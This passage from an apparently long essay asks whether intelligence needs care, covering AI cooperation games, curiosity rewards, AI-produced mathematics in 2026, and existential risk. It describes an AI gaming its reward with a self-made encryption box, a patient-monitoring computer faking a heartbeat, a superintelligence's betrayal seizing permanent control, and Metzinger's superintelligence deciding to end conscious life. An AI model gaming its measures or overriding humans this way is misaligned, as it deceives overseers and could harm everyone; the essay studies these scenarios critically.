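Short experiments are better at exposing failure than at proving success. If five agents empty a lake in three months, researchers don't need a longer test to know that the agents can't manage it. Experimenters can also compare models, change one rule at a time and repeat a game thousands of times, which nobody can do with human civilisations.

Good results are harder to interpret. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games without betraying anyone. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or about 3,000 betrayals in a million games. That might be tolerable among traders, but a single betrayal by a superintelligence could give it permanent control. The calculation also assumes that later games resemble the earlier ones. Models are trained on many discussions of how to play the prisoner's dilemma, so they may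 behave differently when the same choice comes up in a business negotiation. An AI's concern for people would matter most if it had real and irreversible power over them, but no one can safely give it that power as a test.

Scores in these games can't show whether an agent feels care, because an unfeeling system that made the same choices would get the same score. Asking the agent doesn't help much either, since it has learned from many texts how people describe love and worry. Evidence about feeling would have to come from looking inside the system, using a theory of consciousness to decide what to look for.

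The games also end long before values have time to change. A match of 20 rounds may last a few minutes, and Vallinder and Hughes's ten generations all ran on one unchanging model. Over millennia, AIs would retrain or redesign themselves many times, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost its advantage in compassion after just one more round of training. Researchers could simulate much longer histories, with agents that rewrite one another's goals as well as their strategies, but the simulation would include only the kinds of change its designers had thought of.

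## Whether discovery needs minds that care

In 2026, AI systems began to settle mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, although nobody has shown that these systems care about mathematics or anything else. Their success is relevant to an older disagreement about what makes knowledge grow. Some people expect a mind with almost any goal to keep learning, because knowledge will help it achieve that goal. Others think a mind must want knowledge for its own sake. A few hold that lasting progress requires a fuller kind of care, such as devotion to the subject or respect for other people's freedom to criticise.

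### Learning for the sake of something else

The paperclip maker would study physics only as long as each discovery added more to its output than the research took away. Suppose each discovery uses up 1 per cent of its resources, and the first raises its output by 10 per cent, the second by 5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. The machine would stop after four discoveries, because the fifth would add only about 0.6 per cent.

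A real mind couldn't know in advance what a discovery would be worth, so it would have a reason to keep doing research for longer. If it controlled a billion galaxies, a project with a one-in-a-million chance of doubling its output would be worth spending up to 1,000 galaxies on. Number theory had almost no practical use for centuries before engineers built encryption on it, so a patient paperclip maker might do a good deal of pure mathematics. Rivals would also keep it learning, since it could never be sure its defences were good enough.

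A singleton wouldn't face that pressure, and if it wanted only paperclips, it would ignore any question whose answer couldn't affect paperclips, such as how an extinct bird sang. This matters a great deal to someone who hopes that future minds will understand the universe, but not to someone who counts only useful knowledge as progress.

### A reward for curiosity

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since about 1990 on machines that seek knowledge for its own sake. In his *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), a machine earns a reward whenever it gets better at predicting or compressing what it has observed. To compress data is to store it in fewer bits by finding a pattern in it. The reward is roughly

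r = L(old) − L(new)

where L(old) is the number of bits the machine needed to store its observations before it improved its model of the world, and L(new) is the number it needs for the same observations afterwards.

A hypothetical machine watches falling stones and is rewarded for each bit of storage it saves by discovering a pattern. At first it records every position separately, which takes a million bits. Then it discovers that all the stones accelerate at the same rate, so it needs to store only where each one started and a few small errors, which takes 200,000 bits. Its reward is the 800,000 bits saved. Watching more stones the next day brings almost no reward, because it has already learned the law. A blank screen brings none, and neither does random static, which no model can compress. The machine therefore turns away from what it has mastered and what it can't learn, and looks for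 patterns it can learn but hasn't yet.

A simpler kind of curiosity has worked in experiments. In 2018, Yuri Burda, Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded programs for encountering things they failed to predict, and the programs learned to play many video games without being given the score. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the program change the channel, the unpredictable pictures distracted it and greatly slowed its learning. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem in principle because it rewards improvement in prediction, and a program cannot get better at predicting random pictures.

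When Schmidhuber presented his idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, he suggested that such a reward would lead an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn more reward by building a box that encrypts very regular data with a secret key, shows the result and then reveals the key. If the box encrypts a million zeros, the output looks random and takes a million bits to store. Once the AI has the key, it can compress the same record to a few hundred bits. This earns it more than the law of falling stones did, and it can reset the box and repeat this forever without learning anything worth knowing.

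Engineers could try to forbid such boxes and reward only discoveries about the natural world, but nature is full of dull patterns too, and a mind could still spend a billion years studying the cracks in dried mud. Ruling this out would require a standard for which discoveries matter, and the formula doesn't contain one. Human curiosity can also get stuck on trivial puzzles, such as crosswords, but hunger and other needs eventually interrupt it.

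### Whether a curious AI would keep humans

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. That year he argued that an AI devoted to truth would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. He compared humans to chimpanzees, which people could exterminate but are glad to have around.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered him in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say nobody knows how to give an AI a precise desire such as love of truth. They add that even an AI with this desire would probably destroy us as a side effect, because keeping humans isn't the most efficient use of matter for learning about the universe.

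Schmidhuber's formula makes Musk's hope look even weaker. Under this formula, the AI would find humans interesting only while it was still improving its predictions of us. A growing and inventive civilisation might hold its attention for a long time, but so might a war, and the AI would have no reason to prefer peace. It might also learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone, so its interest in us could lead it to harm us.

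### Criticism without limits

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise one another's guesses. A good explanation is hard to vary. The Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter was in the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grief would have explained it equally well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is hard to alter, and it also explains why Australia has summer in January.

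Deutsch sees no limit to discovery, provided that people protect it. He thinks most past societies made little progress because they suppressed new ideas. In his view, scientists have to value truth and be willing to change their minds, and their society has to value tolerance and open debate. He therefore sees moral and scientific progress as connected, and expects people to find and correct errors in both. He also thinks a machine able to create explanations without limit would be a person, and so could question the goals its makers gave it.

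History only partly supports this view. The Soviet Union imprisoned its critics but produced superb mathematicians and launched the first satellite. It also protected Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity from criticism, which badly damaged Soviet genetics for decades. Science apparently needs people to criticize scientific ideas, but a government can sometimes allow that while crushing dissent on other subjects. The critics don't have to be kind either, since scientists who detest each other are often very good at finding each other's mistakes.

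The paperclip maker would be a hard test of Deutsch's view. It could doubt every theory of physics and have thousands of copies of itself criticize each one, yet never question whether paperclips were worth making. Deutsch would have to show that failing to question this one idea would eventually hold back its physics, and the history of science doesn't settle whether it would.

### What Turing's machine left out

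In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) looks for the missing motive in the history of computers. The first computers were people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. Alan Turing described their work as reading what was on the page, replacing it with something else, moving to another page and keeping track of where they were. His automatic computer does the same, and according to the Church–Turing thesis it can calculate anything that a finite mechanical procedure can.

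But the women also had reasons to work carefully. Some may have cared about the mission, some about their families and some about mathematics. Turing left these reasons out because they were irrelevant to his problem. Spivak argues that once machines took over the calculations, care remained with whoever chose the problem, started the machine and interpreted the result.

On his account, to care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to stay faithful to that possibility even when a measurement or a goal proves mistaken. He imagines a computer that is in charge of a patient and has been told that success means detecting a heartbeat. It might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the measurement had failed and rush to the bedside.

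Care, as Spivak describes it, is a demanding form of having a stake, but it doesn't require kindness. He says that care isn't goodness, and he counts Hitler among those who cared. A mathematician could be devoted to a conjecture in this way and still treat her students badly.

He compares intelligence to electric current and care to voltage. Power is current multiplied by voltage, so with no care, no amount of intelligence gets anything done. By the same formula, more intelligence gets more done with the same care. A handful of people who cared could then direct an enormous number of machines that didn't, so a civilisation would need some minds that care, but most of its minds wouldn't have to.

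Spivak's evidence about machines comes mainly from his own work with language models, which go astray unless he keeps checking on them. This could be because they don't care, but poor memory or weak planning could produce much the same behavior. He admits he has no theory of care, and he bets that someone will eventually build machines that care.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. OpenAI claims that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more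 results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can use the model.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable but worries about serious errors in the proofs without Lean versions.

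The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8 has passed a Lean check. The Riemann hypothesis implies a stronger bound of 1/2. If Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the hypothesis stands, it also establishes the October result for the zeta function, but not for the wider family of functions that the October paper covers.

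The model is strong evidence that a system can solve very hard problems without caring about them, unless it has motives nobody has detected. It is also evidence against Deutsch's view if that view requires critics to have moral concerns. Later in October, OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* explains that experts widely believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers rely on it. If the disproof holds up, an AI has successfully criticised an idea that was widely accepted in its field.

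Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for such a system, however, because a proof checker comes very close to measuring what mathematicians want. Medicine, as in Spivak's example of the patient, has no measure as good. Even in mathematics, the measurement can miss something. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, came with a Lean proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

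### Proofs that nobody understands

A correct proof may teach people very little. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). One senior mathematician tried to read an October paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026).

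If knowledge consists of explanations, as Deutsch thinks, such papers add less to it than one might expect from their number. But researchers can sometimes build on a result before they fully understand it. Four other papers in the October release cite the result on the zeta function, and an outside paper soon followed up on it. Machines might also understand proofs that people can't, in which case knowledge would keep growing without us.

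The race between companies may be damaging the open debate that Deutsch considers essential. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. OpenAI has kept back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while five physicists examine it. Consideration for other researchers may therefore help progress even if no one needs it to solve a problem, though AI could still discover more than is lost to this secrecy.

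### Who chose the questions

The October results are mostly evidence about how well an AI solves problems it is given, rather than whether it can come up with its own. OpenAI's researchers compiled sets of unsolved problems to test the model, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24, which cites the New York Times (*AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*). They posed about 4,000 problems, and the company decided which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

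People also supplied the ambition. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a prompt that told the model to solve a problem completely even if it was "open". When Anthropic had Claude search for weaknesses in cryptography that summer, it insisted in its prompts on "genuinely hard findings" rather than easy ones (Willison, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI tried its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. In September, OpenAI said that its "automated research intern", which can do several days' work on a well-defined task, works under human direction and that people still set the company's research priorities.

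There are some signs that AI systems can choose problems too. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the model posed the questions. Leech and colleagues also mention a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. The release appears to include proofs for 90 of them. AI systems can evidently pick out important problems, but they may have learned to do this from mathematicians' writing.

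Solving a long problem also involves choosing smaller ones along the way. Spivak accepts that computers can set these subgoals, but he denies that they yet have any interest of their own in the main goal, or that they would return to an unfinished project unless someone prompted them.

### Evidence that could decide the matter

A better test would give an AI system time and computing power but no list of questions. Years later, mathematicians could judge whether its questions or those chosen by people had led to more research, without knowing which were which. If a system trained only to serve some practical goal produced questions as fruitful as those of a system rewarded for learning, that would be evidence against the need for curiosity. If it neglected research that it had good reason to think would help it, that would weaken the claim that any goal is enough.

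The claim that discovery needs care is harder to test, because its supporters can explain away any success by a machine that seems uncaring. If the machine makes a discovery, they can say that its users supplied the care, and if it works alone for a century, they can say that it must have cared. To avoid this, they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as caring. Spivak's essay suggests some signs, such as returning to an unfinished problem without a reminder and investigating when a measurement stops tracking what it should measure. A system that showed neither sign, exploited every flaw in its scoring, and still chose fruitful questions for decades would be strong evidence against his claim.

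OpenAI already has some useful evidence. Sutherland wants the company to publish the roughly 3,600 problems that its model failed to solve. If it also disclosed who or what wrote each problem, mathematicians could find out whether the model had chosen any of them, and whether those were any good.

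## Whether intelligence would end itself, with or without care

A mind that goes on making discoveries for a million years has to survive for a million years, and some of its discoveries may be new ways to destroy itself. If a civilisation has the same chance r of ending in every year, its chance of lasting T years is

(1 − r)^T

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
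|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | practically none |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | practically none |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.00001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

No civilisation can last for ever at a constant risk of ending, but one might if its risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of never ending is about 82 per cent. Settling other stars would also help, because survivors elsewhere could resettle a system after a local disaster, but it would protect less against dangers that can travel, such as a war or a hostile AI. Some researchers doubt that intelligence could push its risks very low and keep them there without care, or at least restraint.

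### Inventions that destroy their inventors

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that continued progress will therefore at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes a great deal. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

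Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, a threshold well short of extinction.

The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A worse invention would let one person kill everybody. The formula for survival would then apply to people as well as to years. If each of 10 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of being willing to use the weapon, the chance that nobody is willing is about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance that nobody is willing, each person's chance would have to fall to about one in 100 billion. A society could therefore be very kind on average and still include someone willing to use the weapon.

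Bostrom therefore expects that making people kinder would do little to reduce the risk in such a world. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce it by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to ruin civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 would-be destroyers, and the number needed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the group to 5,000 would help only if more than 5,000 were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

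Concern for others would help much more where a few governments or AIs hold all the destructive power. If two states could each win a nuclear war by striking first, mutual fear might easily start one. The danger would be far smaller if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

But people who mean well and care deeply about one another can still make dangerous mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. During the Second World War, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one.

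Bostrom's remedies are much more effective policing and global government, which bring the dangers of central control that Carlsmith describes. They would restrain people whether or not anyone cared, so the argument supports restraint more than care. Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He writes in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do increasing damage with weapons such as bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely disasters leads to bad policy. The lack of a trend is reassuring about familiar weapons, but we can infer little from it about an invention unlike any before it.

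### Growth that outruns its resources

A civilisation might also destroy itself slowly, by growing faster than its resources allow. This possibility may explain the Fermi paradox. A civilisation could spread through our galaxy in roughly 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so one might expect aliens to have arrived by now, yet we see none. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) suggest that exponential growth can't last, so fast-growing civilisations collapse or slow down, and the slow ones haven't had time to reach us.

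Exponential growth has to stop, because any lineage that kept it up would run out of material, but it can stop without a collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum give examples with and without a collapse. They write that people on Easter Island are thought to have used up their resources before the population fell sharply, though later research has cast doubt on that account. The !Kung San of the Kalahari grew slowly, and they are just as intelligent as anyone else.

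Mortal people may need to care about others in order to slow down. Someone who expects to live another 50 years has no selfish reason to save a forest that will last 60, so its survival depends on whether she cares about those who come after her. A mind that expected to live a million years would protect the forest for its own use. Long life could therefore lead to some of the restraint that, among humans, comes from concern for descendants.

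Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that our failure to find extraterrestrial civilizations makes it somewhat more likely that humanity must limit its growth. They don't treat this as proof, because the limit might lie far beyond one planet, or lasting growth might be possible even though no civilization has managed it.

### Intelligence and extinction on Earth

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Horseshoe crabs have changed little in 450 million years, and cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, have existed for around 3 billion.

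Large brains may even put a species at risk. Klotz cites research by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Sol and colleagues found that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild, so a large brain might protect an individual while endangering its species. Intelligence also does not appear among the traits that helped animals survive mass extinctions. An asteroid killed about 76 per cent of species 66 million years ago. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and live in burrows or water, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards.

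Klotz also describes an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy in nature that threatens the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Humans also belong to a larger group, the vertebrates, that is over 500 million years old. A typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. Klotz acknowledges that his long-lived examples are survivors and that many other simple lineages died out.

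The mass extinctions are not evidence about general intelligence either, because no species had it at the time. Unlike the dinosaurs, humans can change a small asteroid's orbit, as NASA did in 2022. And even horseshoe crabs will survive the ageing of the Sun only if an intelligent species moves them. Klotz accepts that intelligence might prevent some extinctions, but he thinks intelligent species create dangers faster than they learn to control them. His claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves is doubtful, because cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them and may have helped cause a severe ice age.

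The evidence shows that life can last a very long time without intelligence, and that 300,000 years is too short to judge whether intelligence lasts. It gives much weaker support to the claim that intelligence destroys itself. Klotz's most important point for AI is that a superintelligence with good values could still be dangerous, because the knowledge used to make cures can also be used to make diseases. If so, care isn't enough for survival, though it could still affect whether someone chose to make a cure or a disease.

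### Whether prudence is enough

A singleton would have strong reasons not to destroy itself, even if it wanted only paperclips. It would bear the whole loss from any disaster, and because it would have no rivals to hurry it, it could spend a thousand years checking an experiment before running it.

But a perfectly calculating mind can still take enormous risks. Suppose an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the paperclip maker and otherwise doubles the number of paperclips it will ever make. On average it gains 80 per cent, so it goes ahead. It would accept 20 such gambles in a row, though its chance of surviving them all would be about 12 per cent. A mind that wanted as many happy lives as possible might reason in the same way. One that was content with a modest number of paperclips, or of happy lives, would refuse the first gamble. A singleton's survival could therefore depend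 less on whether it cares about others than on whether a limited amount of what it wants would satisfy it.

Rivals have a further reason to take risks. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the American atomic bomb project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would take another ten years. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Concern for the people Hitler might conquer would have been one of their reasons.

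Selfish rivals could be trapped like the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, but with everyone's survival at risk. Suppose ten equal rivals each own 10 units of resources. A new technology lets its developer take 5 units from the others but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A rival that develops it alone can expect

0.99 × 15 = 14.85

so it gains 4.85 units, while the others together lose 5.85. Each rival does better by developing the technology whatever the others do. If all ten develop it, they take equal amounts from one another, and each can expect only 9.04 units because there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

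A rival's concern for others would stop it from going first only if it valued their resources at more than about 83 per cent of its own. An agreement they could all enforce would stop even completely selfish rivals, so prudence can be enough among many minds if they can check on one another and punish cheats.

Rivals who love one another can still make separate mistakes. If 100 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly judging a fatal experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one of them runs it is about 63 per cent. They would need a rule that nobody goes ahead until the others have checked the reasoning.

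### Compassion as a reason to stop

Care could also lead a mind to end intelligence on purpose. Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017) describes a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and reasons about ethics better than any human. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds far more suffering and frustration than the creatures notice. It concludes that its main duty is to reduce suffering, because suffering is more urgent than happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that it would be best for all future conscious beings on the planet never to exist.

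The superintelligence can explain why humans would reject this conclusion. Evolution has given them what Metzinger calls "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living. The superintelligence has no such bias and would end its own existence if it saw good reasons to.

Metzinger, a philosopher, offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. Metzinger admits that the claim about how much creatures suffer might be false, or that people could make it false. A kind superintelligence might rebuild human minds so that life was good for them. He adds that this wouldn't help wild animals, even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

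The argument also depends on how much happiness counts. Suppose a life contains 90 hours of happiness and 10 hours of equally intense suffering. If an hour of suffering counts w times as much as an hour of happiness, the balance is 90 − 10w, which is positive as long as w is below 9. If only suffering counts, the 90 hours don't matter, and a galaxy of joyful people is worse than an empty one if one of them has a headache. Many people reject suffering-only ethics for this reason. Its defenders can reply that an empty galaxy contains nobody who is deprived of happiness.

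In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor agrees that suffering may matter more than happiness but thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals. Someone may want to finish a book or see her grandchildren grow up even if the years ahead contain more pain than pleasure. Gloor also doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. Its designers would have to decide whether it should follow people's present wishes or those they would have if better informed, and whether the desire to live could ever count as a bias. If the machine couldn't persuade people by honest argument that they had misunderstood their own values, its conclusion might only reflect its designers' assumptions.

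A machine that cared only about preventing suffering would have a reason to outlive everyone else. Animals that suffer might evolve again on Earth or already exist on other planets, and the machine couldn't help them if it had switched itself off. It might peacefully end conscious life and then watch over empty planets for billions of years, so that intelligence survived without any conscious experience.

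Concern about suffering can also be a reason not to expand into space. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets, run detailed simulations of creatures in pain, or use computer programs that suffer as they work. He thinks a paperclip-making AI could cause suffering too, since it would need intelligent workers and might experiment on conscious beings.

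However, staying at home might not reduce suffering if others colonised space instead. In one of Tomasik's examples, colonists with human values would cause half as much suffering as aliens. Human colonisation would then cause less expected suffering if the chance of aliens taking our place was above 50 per cent. If the colonists also had a 50 per cent chance of losing control to something as bad as the aliens, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

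Tomasik advises people who share his worries not to fight colonisation. Those who keep developing the technology will eventually hold most of the power, so he would rather accept expansion in return for protections against suffering. Gloor similarly wants a future that as many people as possible can support, which he thinks probably rules out universal anti-natalism.

Minds that end themselves out of compassion leave the future to minds that don't. Compassion could therefore end intelligence only if every mind agreed, or if one mind had the power to decide for the rest. Such a mind, called a singleton, would avoid dangerous races between rivals, but nobody could overrule it if it became convinced that existence was a mistake.

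### What an empty sky can show

If other civilisations had usually destroyed themselves, that would be a bad sign for ours. But *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that we shouldn't be surprised to see no others, even if civilisations tend to last. Scientists usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain its value is.

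In a simple example, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors. If the best guess for each factor is 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty one is almost impossible. If each factor could instead be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is the same, but several factors may be very low together, and the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time. When Sandberg and colleagues combined published estimates in a similar way, they found a chance of about 30 per cent that we are alone in the galaxy.

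Self-destruction is a poor explanation for the silence from other civilisations unless almost none escape it. If 10,000 civilisations arose and 99 per cent destroyed themselves, 100 would remain. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty about how often life begins spans at least 200 powers of ten, while the uncertainty about how long civilisations last spans about eight. The silence is therefore much more likely to mean that life rarely begins, and they conclude that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival.

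Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, reach a gloomier figure by assuming that intelligent life is common. In their most optimistic scenario, the absence of detected alien signals implies that technological civilisations last no more than 5,000 years. They stress that this is an upper limit and not a prediction, and it doesn't apply if intelligent life is rare.

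Civilisations may also exist without our noticing them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call aliens "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they don't. Quiet aliens needn't be dead, and they could be kind or cruel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that slow, quiet expansion may be the rational way to grow sustainably. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) proposes that limits to technology might leave civilisations with little reason to explore. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) examines the possibility that a silent civilisation may recover.

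Even loud aliens could be common across the universe as a whole. If they travel at close to the speed of light, the light from their colonies arrives only shortly before they do, so most observers at a time like ours would see an empty sky. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. This estimate depends on their assumptions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because they use loud aliens to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history.

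If their model is right, finding several dead civilisations nearby would be bad news for anyone who hopes that humanity's descendants will spread across the universe. Loud civilisations are rare in the model, so if quiet ones were common, very few of them could ever become loud. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect at least one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 go on to become loud.

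None of this shows whether the missing civilisations cared about anything. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) suggests that falling birth rates end civilisations. It also suggests that machines never become conscious, because we would see conscious machines colonising the galaxy. But a machine that felt nothing and only wanted to make paperclips would have just as much reason to colonise it, and conscious machines might prefer not to. From Earth, a civilisation that died in a war would look the same as one that had peacefully decided to have no more children.
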